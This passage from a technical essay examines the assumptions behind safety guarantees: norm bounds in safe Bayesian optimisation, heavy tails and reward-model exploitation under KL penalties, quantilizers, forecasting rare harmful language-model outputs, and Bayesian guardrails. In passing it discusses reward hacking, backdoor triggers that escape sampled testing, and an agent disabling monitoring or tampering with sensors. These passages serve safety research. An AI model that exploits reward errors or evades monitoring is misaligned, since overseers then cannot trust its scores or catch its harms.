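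A band can fail at a setting that SafeOpt never tries, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety limit a little below each function's average and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest measured slope. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions, and the average violation rate was 3.95%. The researchers then computed β from the formula with δ = 1%, assuming different values for the norm. The table also includes LoSBO, their own alternative, which uses a slope limit and no norm. "Performance" is how far the value at the chosen setting was above the safety limit, as a share of the maximum possible.

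| Method | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Runs that never started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

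With the true norm there were no violations, as the theorem guarantees. But the experimenters knew the true norm only because they had built the functions, and even with it, nearly a third of the runs failed to get started.

The row for an assumed norm of 2.5 shows how this assumption can fail unnoticed. The average violation rate is 0.859%, below the permitted 1%, so someone who checked only the average would conclude that the guarantee held. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and for one function the rate was more than thirteen times that. An engineer tuning a single machine has only one function and cannot tell whether its violation rate exceeds the limit.

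A wrong kernel can also lead to safety violations. They occurred when Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a kernel with a length scale (the distance over which it treats inputs as similar) four times too long. Stenger and colleagues cite a practical application in which misspecified Gaussian process settings led to violations.

### Why data give only a lower bound on the norm

The obvious remedy is to estimate the norm from measurements. But even perfect measurements, with no noise at all, give only a lower bound:

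1. Measure f exactly at n inputs. Of all the functions in the space that pass through the measurements, one has the smallest norm. Call it s. It is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the tested inputs, so anyone can compute its norm.
2. Let r = f − s be the part of f that s misses. Since f and s agree at every tested input, r is zero there.
3. In an RKHS, the inner product of r with the bump centred on an input equals the value of r at that input. Here that value is zero, so r is perpendicular to every bump in s, and therefore to s itself.
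4. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖r‖².
5. The measurements determine s, but r could be any function in the space that is zero at the tested inputs, multiplied by any number. So ‖f‖ is at least ‖s‖, and the data set no upper limit.

If ‖s‖ is above B, then B is wrong, but B may still be far too small even if ‖s‖ is below it. Counting the peaks of a distribution is one-sided in the same way.

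The same decomposition bounds the error of s at an untested input x by P(x) · ‖r‖, where P(x) depends only on the kernel and the test locations. P(x) is computable, so the only unknown in the bound is ‖r‖, and the measurements contain no information about it.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, such as one that treats it as an energy that increases with rapid oscillations. They found none that turns realistic knowledge of a machine, from outside the data, into a number, except in trivial cases. Choosing a huge B to be cautious doesn't work well either. In their experiments, setting B to twice the true norm stopped two-thirds of the runs from starting, and nobody can judge which values are cautious without a sense of the norm's usual size.

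Researchers still assume that the norm is known, as in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025). *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption for systems that act over many steps. It requires a prior model of the system's dynamics and a known bound on the RKHS norm of that model's error. The paper explains that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown dynamics.

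### Confidence bands cannot adapt to unknown smoothness

A better statistical method might learn the smoothness along with the function. Statisticians have studied whether this is possible for confidence bands like SafeOpt's, which are regions around an estimate that contain the entire true function with, say, 95% probability. Ideally, a band would be narrow for a smooth function and wide for a rough one, without anyone specifying the smoothness in advance.

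Let s now stand for the degree of smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With n noisy observations, the best achievable worst-case error shrinks in proportion to (n/log n)^(−s/(2s+1)), so smoother functions are easier to estimate. Some estimators reach this rate without knowing s. But a confidence band must also bound how large the error might be, and Low proved in 1997 that no band can do this while adapting to an unknown s. Bull (2011) explains why in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*. A "deceptive" function looks smooth at the level of detail the data can resolve but is rough at finer levels. A band that is valid for deceptive functions must also be wide for the smooth functions they resemble.

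Allowing for rougher functions can make a confidence band much wider. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2020) explains that a band valid over a range of smoothness shrinks only at the rate for the roughest functions in the range, even if the true function is very smooth. Suppose the true smoothness s is 2 but the band must allow for s = 0.5. Leaving constants aside, the band is about 4 times wider than it needs to be when n/log n is 10,000, and about 16 times wider when it is 100 million, even though the band itself narrows as n grows.

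Adaptation becomes possible again under an added assumption called self-similarity, which requires a function to be about as rough at fine scales as at coarse ones. The roughness at fine scales can then be inferred from the coarse scales, which the data can resolve. In Bull's version, a function is a sum of small localised waves at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with each level's waves half as wide as the previous level's. The condition has two parameters, a fraction ε and a whole number ρ. For every level j, at some level between j and ρj, the function must have at least ε times the greatest roughness that its smoothness class permits.

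Bull proved that this condition is enough to build adaptive bands and is close to the weakest that works. If ρ may grow without limit as the levels get finer, however slowly, adaptive bands are impossible again. This is true even if people accept a band that is eventually right for every function but never know when it has become right.

Bull defended self-similarity by showing that if someone generates a function by choosing the size of each wave at random in a natural way, then with probability one it satisfies the condition for at least one choice of ε and ρ. This gives limited reassurance about safety, because a user has to choose one ε and one ρ, and for any particular choice a function generated this way has a positive probability of failing. There is also little reason to think that dangerous systems are random draws, since some, such as a classifier with a planted backdoor, are deceptive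 by design.

Choosing ε also involves a trade-off. Armstrong proved that the width of an adaptive band must grow in proportion to ε^(−1/(2s+1)). For s = 1, making ε a thousand times smaller makes the band ten times wider. The data can't determine ε either, because a band that allows for a small ε is widened by the full amount even when the true function satisfies the condition with a larger one. Bull suggests setting the parameters from knowledge of the field or by convention, as people do with the 95% confidence level, and leaves open whether that is good enough in practice. A convention may be acceptable for reporting a scientific estimate, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a machine won't injure anyone, because the limit on the probability of harm would depend on a number chosen for convenience.

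### Using only a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues responded to the problem with the norm by removing it from the safety calculation. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), assumes that f has Lipschitz constant at most L and that no measurement is wrong by more than E. After measuring y at setting x, the algorithm adds x′ to the safe list if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

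The true performance at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can reduce it by at most L · d(x, x′), so performance at x′ is at least h. If the assumptions hold, every trial is therefore certain to be safe. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try next, but a poor choice of kernel or β can only slow the search.

LoSBO had no violations in the experiments and the best performance in the table. However, the experimenters calculated the slope limit L from the true function, just as they had given SafeOpt the true norm, and they knew the noise limit because they had generated the noise. The comparison shows that a correct slope limit is more useful than a correct norm, but not that users can find a correct slope limit.

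Engineers have a better chance of finding a limit on the slope, L, because a slope has a physical meaning, such as how much a car's tracking error can rise for each unit of change in the steering controller. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Stenger and colleagues agree that simulation could help but warn that finding a limit is "not trivial". A limit from a simulation also depends on the simulation being accurate where the function is steepest.

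Estimating L from trials on the real machine would be circular, because L is needed to determine which trials are safe. The estimate could also be too low. A tyre's grip changes gradually until the tyre starts to slide, then abruptly, so slopes measured well inside the safe region could be much gentler than those at its edge. If performance jumps at some setting, no finite L is correct.

Slope limits also become less useful when errors accumulate over time. If an error in a robot's predicted position can double at each step, twenty steps can multiply it by about a million. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that an analysis based on Lipschitz conditions for the costs, rewards, dynamics and policies would need data that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

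### Estimating the norm with a further assumption

Other researchers have kept the norm and added an assumption that lets them estimate it. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the noisy data, compute their norms and use one of the largest as B. They prove that B is probably large enough if the norms of the true function and the simulated ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Their formula then requires only 64 simulated functions for 99% confidence that B is large enough with probability 90%. So few are enough because the proof assumes that the real machine is typical of the simulated population.

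A later method, from *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), does not use the norm. Instead, the user chooses a distribution over whole functions, which can include functions with jumps. The method samples functions from it, adjusts each to fit the data, and takes the band between the highest and lowest sampled values at each setting. Tokmak and colleagues used this band to tune a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, without a safety violation. The guarantee assumes that the pendulum's true function comes from the same distribution as the samples, but one pendulum provides only one function, which is very little evidence about a distribution of functions. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on this modelling choice and that methods of this type do not protect against the worst case.

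Wenzel and colleagues keep the function f fixed and estimate its norm by extrapolation. As the grid of measurements becomes denser, the norm of the smallest-norm function through them rises toward ‖f‖. They prove that if f is somewhat smoother than RKHS membership requires, the norm of the difference between f and this smallest-norm function shrinks at least as fast as a power of the grid spacing. Their first algorithm fits a curve to the rising norms to find where they level out. The second uses the differences between successive grids to estimate an upper bound.

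The estimates were very close wherever the true norm was known. For sin(2πx) under the roughest kernel, the true norm is 4.49880 and the first algorithm gave 4.49859. The second algorithm, which the paper says always gave an upper bound, gave 4.49873, slightly below the true norm. The error is negligible in practice, but it shows that the result is an estimate and not a proved limit. Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because the theorem applies as the grid spacing approaches zero, which no real grid reaches.

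A function could be smooth enough for the theorem and still have a spike narrower than the finest grid spacing. The measured norms would level out as if the spike were absent. Wenzel and colleagues point out that a function outside the RKHS would be detectable because the norms would keep growing, but on a finite grid that growth may not have begun. Extrapolating from coarse grids to fine ones therefore requires something much like self-similarity.

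The method also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid of inputs, all of them safe to try. An engineer tuning an unfamiliar robot can meet none of these requirements. They are more realistic when f is itself a computation. In one of Wenzel and colleagues' examples, f is a controller for a chemical reactor that solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the aim is to replace it with a faster approximation. Running the original controller on a computer is safe and noise-free. Their estimated norm gave an error bound for an approximation built from 50 points, and they found no violations of the bound on a grid of 10,000 points. For now, the need for a dense grid restricts the method to problems with few variables.

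### Building smoothness in

Randomised smoothing changes a system instead of assuming that it is smooth. Suppose nobody knows how sharply an image classifier's labels change between similar images. The new system makes many copies of each image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

The noise follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of image x gets a particular label. For two images x and x′ a small distance d(x, x′) apart, the distributions of noisy copies largely overlap, so the probability of landing in any given region is nearly the same for both. The difference is at most about 0.4 · d(x, x′)/σ, so p has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ. This limit is a theorem about the noise, so it holds however erratic the original classifier is.

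With σ = 0.5, the constant is about 0.8. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the label "stop sign", then by the 3/n rule p is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. The rule's conditions hold here because the tester generates the noise and can make the draws independent. The label cannot change until p falls to 50%, which requires moving the image by at least (0.997 − 0.5)/0.8, or about 0.62. Using the exact shape of the normal distribution extends this distance to about 1.37.

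The certificate still relies on distance being a good measure of similarity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.62 covers changing each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.0062, which is hardly visible. Shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel can produce a much greater distance, although a person would see the same sign. The guarantee covers the first change but may not cover the second, so anyone relying on it has to assume that the changes that matter in use lie within the certified distance. The certificate also shows only that the label stays the same nearby, not that it is correct. If the image is really a speed-limit sign, the classifier gives the same wrong label to every image within the certified distance. A larger σ certifies larger distances for the same p, but it also blurs details the classifier needs, so p tends to fall.

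Engineers can smooth a classifier because they can run it on as many noisy inputs as they like without hurting anyone. SafeOpt's unknown function is the response of a physical machine. Averaging that response over random changes to the settings would also give a smooth function, but measuring the average would require running the machine at those settings, some of which might be unsafe. Even if the average were good, individual settings could still be unsafe. For an AI system that acts in the world, engineers can smooth how its outputs depend on its inputs, but they would still have to assume that the harm its actions cause varies smoothly.

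## Thin tails, the assumption that extreme errors are very rare

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. A distribution has a light, or thin, upper tail if the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, as it does for the normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential. In symbols, X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

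e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

Because the definition concerns a limit, no finite sample can establish which kind of tail a distribution has. Suppose errors up to 9.2 follow the rule Pr(X > x) = e^(−x), so about one error in 10,000 is larger than 9.2. Beyond that point, the probability might keep falling exponentially, or it might fall only in proportion to 1/x². The chance of an error above 1,000 is less than one in 10^434 with the exponential tail and about one in 120 million with the 1/x² tail. A sample of 1,000 errors has about a 90% chance of containing none above 9.2, and such a sample cannot distinguish the two tails. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound on how often errors above 9.2 occur, but not on how large they can be.

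### KL penalties and catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often train a language model to produce text that scores highly under a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, so developers also penalise the trained model for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If text x has probability P(x) under the trained model and Q(x) under the reference model, then

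KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

measured in units called nats. Training maximises the expected score minus β times this quantity, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a model close to the reference model cannot exploit the reward model's errors very much.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that how much the expected score can rise under a small KL divergence from the reference model depends on the score's tails. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the text's true quality and X is the reward model's error. If U is light-tailed under the reference model, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the expected score. If U is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some model has an expected score above M and a KL divergence below ε. When V is light-tailed, true quality hardly improves in such a model,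 so nearly all of the extra score is error. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof constructs the model directly:

1. Choose a high score t. Raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and keep the relative probabilities of texts on each side of t unchanged.
2. The expected score rises by about c or more, because texts with probability c/t now contribute at least t each.
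3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/Pr(U > t)), where Pr is the probability under the reference model.
4. With an exponential tail, Pr(U > t) = e^(−t), so the logarithm is t and the cost stays near c for every large t. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as t increases.

A single response is enough to show the effect. Suppose the reference model produces a certain text once in a billion responses. Raising its probability to 1%, and scaling down all other probabilities proportionally, gives a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.01 · ln(10^7) + 0.99 · ln(0.99), or about 0.15 nats. If the reward model overrates that text by 1,000,000, the expected score rises by 10,000, and β would have to exceed 66,000 for the KL penalty to outweigh the gain. If errors followed a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion error would be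 about six standard deviations, and the same change would raise the expected score by only 0.06 standard deviations.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A training run that never produces the one-in-a-billion text gets no signal to make it more common. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the score and the KL divergence both grow without limit, so true quality could grow too. They are more worried about the training runs that hold the KL divergence near a fixed value. In those runs, making an error more severe adds no divergence, while making good answers more common uses up some of the permitted amount.

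Light tails are not sufficient for a good result either. Kwa and colleagues proved that expected quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, the score varies continuously, and error is independent of quality. Their counterexample without independence has quality normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error is zero except on mediocre texts, those with quality between −1 and 1, where it is normal with standard deviation 2. Errors are then light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the texts that pass a very high score threshold are mediocre ones with large errors, so raising the threshold never brings average quality above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1.)

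In practice, a reward model's errors are probably not independent of true quality. Earlier experiments found that pushing the scores of small reward models too high makes true quality fall, even though open reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training with reward models has worked so far.

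### Penalising large ratios more heavily

KL divergence is small in the example because it averages the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), and the logarithm of ten million is only 16. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi divergence instead, which gives large ratios more weight. The order-2 version, ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x), is about 11.5 nats for the one-in-a-billion text, compared with 0.15 for KL divergence.

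Under one theorem, a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the rise in expected score if, for some positive K and θ, the probability of a score more than x from its mean is at most 2e^(−(x/K)^θ). Values of θ below 1 allow some heavy tails, but no θ allows a tail that falls like 1/x². The limit on the rise also depends on K and θ, which a sample cannot bound for the same reason that it cannot rule out a heavy tail. The theorem therefore replaces one tail assumption with a weaker one.

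To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on artificially heavy-tailed scores, made by raising a reward model's outputs to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. They estimated true quality with a stronger reward model used only for evaluation. This evaluator's scores rose and then collapsed during training with the KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. All the runs used the same β, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty overall. The evaluator is also a learned model and makes errors.

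### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits every ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented in 2016. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility under its own imperfect goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to γ.

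Let c(a) be the cost of action a that the goal omits, and suppose c(a) is never negative. The cost bound takes three steps:

1. The best fraction q has total probability q under γ. Restricting the choice to it divides each remaining action's probability by q, and every other action gets probability zero.
2. No action's probability therefore exceeds γ(a)/q. This includes actions tied at the cutoff if they share what is left in proportion to γ, as in the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).
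3. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives an expected cost of at most (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a), which is 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from γ.

With q = 1%, a disaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance under γ has at most a one-in-ten-million chance under the quantilizer. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Taking the best of n sampled responses, a common method with language models, similarly makes no response more than n times as likely.

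A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under its base distribution γ, and this bound requires no assumption about tails. But a useful guarantee also needs a limit on the expected cost under γ, and Bahadur and Savage's theorem implies that no sample of actions can supply one unless something else caps the cost. If rare disasters give γ an expected cost of 100, a quantilizer with q = 1% could raise it to 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same difficulty in estimating the expected error, and warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

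*When to use quantilization* defends the assumption by arguing that people who specify a goal may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make. This is plausible for frequent mistakes, but it gives little reassurance about a mistake that a person makes once in a million decisions and a quantilizer makes once in ten thousand.

The trusted distribution may also be wrong. If γ is a model trained to imitate a person, it can give a small probability to actions the person would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this problem for KL penalties, where an optimiser can exploit strange possibilities that the imitator is too uncertain to rule out. The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which assigns lower probabilities when it is uncertain. It proves that, with suitable settings, the resulting penalty is at least as strong as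 one based on the person's actual policy. But there may be no policy close to such an imitator, so the system may have to keep asking for human help.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also perform badly in repeated games, because the bound applies to each choice separately. A quantilizer with q = 10% can make any single action at most ten times as likely as it is under γ. But if some harm requires a sequence of ten specific actions and the quantilizer picks each one separately, the whole sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. Treating the ten-step plan as a single action restores the limit of ten, but then γ must be a trustworthy distribution over entire plans.

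### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to estimate what lies beyond a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict how a model would behave over many more queries than its developers had tested. For each query they measured p, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even when every observed response is harmless. They then converted p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumed that for high scores

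ln Pr(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

This straight line is the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of a large sample can approach under fairly general conditions. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line.

The assumption implies that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third at each further tenfold step, p is at least about 1 in 460 for the riskiest 0.01% and 1 in 60 for the riskiest 0.001%.

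Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they forecast the highest p among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

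Inaccurate forecasts matter more for safety than accurate ones. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than a thousand.

Extrapolation misleads if the sample has not reached the part of the tail where the line is straight, or if the true tail has another shape. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training, which is suggestive but not a proof. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, although large deployments handle billions of queries. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a rare kind of query can make the forecast wrong. If one query in 100,000 contains a phrase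 that triggers a backdoor, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores contain no trace of it.

Measuring p takes many samples when p is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from a version of the model altered to behave unsafely. It weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so the estimate is still correct on average. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the weights can have extreme values too. If the original model causes harm in a way that the altered model rarely does, most sets of samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

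Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly alter p. Rewording one query raised the estimate for the model Qwen2.5-7B from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. They then used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But the set contained 25 versions of each original query, so most of the remaining queries were rewordings of ones already tested. This made the task easier than predicting what new users will ask.

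### Testing for heavy tails, and removing them

Statisticians can estimate how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample. The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail follows a power law such as 1/x², the estimate settles near a constant over a range of k. Kwa and colleagues applied this and other checks to two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked approximately normal, and the Hill estimate never settled. The results for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. These checks can reveal a heavy tail only if it begins within the sample. The checks also used scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores could in principle hide heavy-tailed errors if quality offset them.

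A deliberate search can reach outputs that sampling misses. Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for text that the Starling reward model scored highly, and found little to exploit. The best text they found had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the chatbot. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot and raise the average score by less than 0.03. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) later reported nonsense text that other reward models gave extremely high scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit such weaknesses under a KL penalty, its scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, although they describe open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. This shows that normal-looking scores on ordinary text are weak evidence about the scores a trained model can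 reach. It does not show that the heavy-tailed case of the theorem about KL penalties applies, because that theorem concerns the tail under the reference model.

Developers can also enforce light tails by capping the reward. If every score lies between 0 and B, the expected score can rise by at most B · √(KL/2), or about 0.27B for a divergence of 0.15 nats, and this bound requires no assumption about the tail. The cap must apply to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average score instead favours shrinking the KL divergence towards zero, which returns quality to the reference model's level.

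Capping rewards works well in some settings, such as Atari games, where researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But it can create errors when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell beyond the cap. A cap also limits only the reward model's score, not the harm that a highly scored output can do.

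## Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses

Realizability is the assumption that the true process P*, which produces the data, belongs to the set H of hypotheses a learner considers. If P* is not in H, the learner's model is misspecified.

A Bayesian learner also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. The prior contains a grain of truth if it gives P* a probability above zero, even one in a billion. This condition can differ from realizability, although many writers treat the two as the same. For example, a prior spread evenly over every possible bias of a coin includes the fair coin but gives that exact bias a probability of zero. Theorems about such priors need extra conditions, such as smoothness.

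If a Bayesian learner's prior contains a grain of truth, its predictions eventually match what happens. But according to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, this holds only for the policy the learner follows, and the learner may stay wrong about the results of other policies. A system that has never disabled its monitoring could therefore satisfy the assumption and still be wrong about what would happen if it did.

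### Updating when every hypothesis is false

Suppose a learner considers two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The real coin is fair. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 30% coin are

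(0.3^50 · 0.7^50) / (0.8^50 · 0.2^50) = (0.21/0.16)^50 ≈ 800,000 to 1.

Another 100 tosses would multiply the odds by roughly 800,000 again. Updating favours the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if it is a poor one. The divergence is 0.09 nats for the 30% coin and 0.22 for the 80% coin. If heads stood for harm, the learner would report a 30% risk with near certainty when the true risk was 50%.

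A predictive check would expose this error because it compares the data with what the favoured hypothesis predicts, whereas updating only compares the hypotheses with each other. A coin with a 30% chance of heads gives 50 or more heads in 100 tosses about once in 45,000 attempts, so anyone who ran the check would suspect that something was wrong with the list of hypotheses.

The check works because the error affects data the learner already has. Suppose instead that the learner considers every possible bias, but that under every hypothesis a red button beside the coin does nothing. The forecasts for the coin will pass every check, after 100 tosses or a million, but nobody has pressed the button, so there is nothing to compare with the forecast for it. Predictive checks can therefore refute realizability but cannot confirm it, and they miss any error confined to events nobody has seen (a silent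 failure).

### Posteriors that never settle

In the first example the learner settles on an answer, but if the two hypotheses are 30% and 70% heads, it never does. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin this difference repeatedly drifts away from zero and always returns. After 10,000 tosses a typical difference is 100, which gives odds of more than 10^36 to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. Later the learner will be just as certain of the other. *Embedded Agency* lists endless oscillation among the possible effects of misspecification, along with badly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages.

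Even a learner that considers every bias can fail in this way if the data are not independent tosses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two-thirds to that run's outcome, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other outcome.

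Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a more practical case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017). Their learner fitted straight-line relationships and assumed the noise was equally large everywhere, when it actually varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models. Their remedy gives each observation less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes and estimates from the data how much less.

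### A bound from the most pessimistic plausible theory

Some AI safety proposals use Bayesian learning to bound the probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one unknown hypothesis in a set is correct. If the highest risk that any hypothesis in the set assigns to an action is 2%, the true risk is at most 2%. The paper's bounds apply this idea after excluding hypotheses that the data have made implausible.

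The first bound needs three premises:

1. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
2. The theories can be listed one by one, and no two are the same distribution.
3. The true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero.

The posterior then converges on the true theory. So from some sample size N onwards, the theory that maximizes posterior probability times predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem does not give the value of N, so a user never knows whether the sample is big enough.

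The second bound drops the first premise and allows duplicate theories, which makes it more realistic. It works as follows:

1. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability does not rise on average.
2. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.
3. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it.
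4. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory always stays in the set that is left, with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true risk.

Choosing α requires a lower bound on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody has identified. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit in a theory's description, and the true theory takes 100 bits to describe. Its prior is then about 8 × 10^−31, and for δ = 1%, α must be below 8 × 10^−33. A guardrail with such a small α has to account for very improbable theories.

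Suppose the true theory is missing from the two-coin example. Heads again stands for harm and α is one in a billion, but the real coin lands heads 50% of the time, which matches neither theory. For about the first 150 tosses, the set contains both coins, so the guardrail reports a risk of at most 80%, which is correct by luck. Then the 80% coin drops out, and the guardrail reports a risk of at most 30%, which is too low. Bengio and colleagues note that without the true theory, the posterior can still converge on the theories closest to it. That helps with prediction, but the closest theory overall may be badly wrong about harm.

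The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. The agent began with a uniform prior over 1,024 possible settings of the machine, one of them correct, so realizability held by construction. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the posterior.

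The theorem gives no guarantee in this experiment once α exceeds about 1/1,024. The bound still held much more often than the theorem required, but for large α this was mostly because of the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm.

A small α does help with one problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record harm. The two make identical predictions while the sensors work. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both very probably stay in the set until the sensors first fail. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, but only if the prior includes the first theory and harm under that theory includes tampering.

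### LawZero's disinterested predictor

LawZero, a research organisation, wants to build an AI system that makes predictions but has no stake in their effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives separate arguments that such a predictor would be accurate and that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

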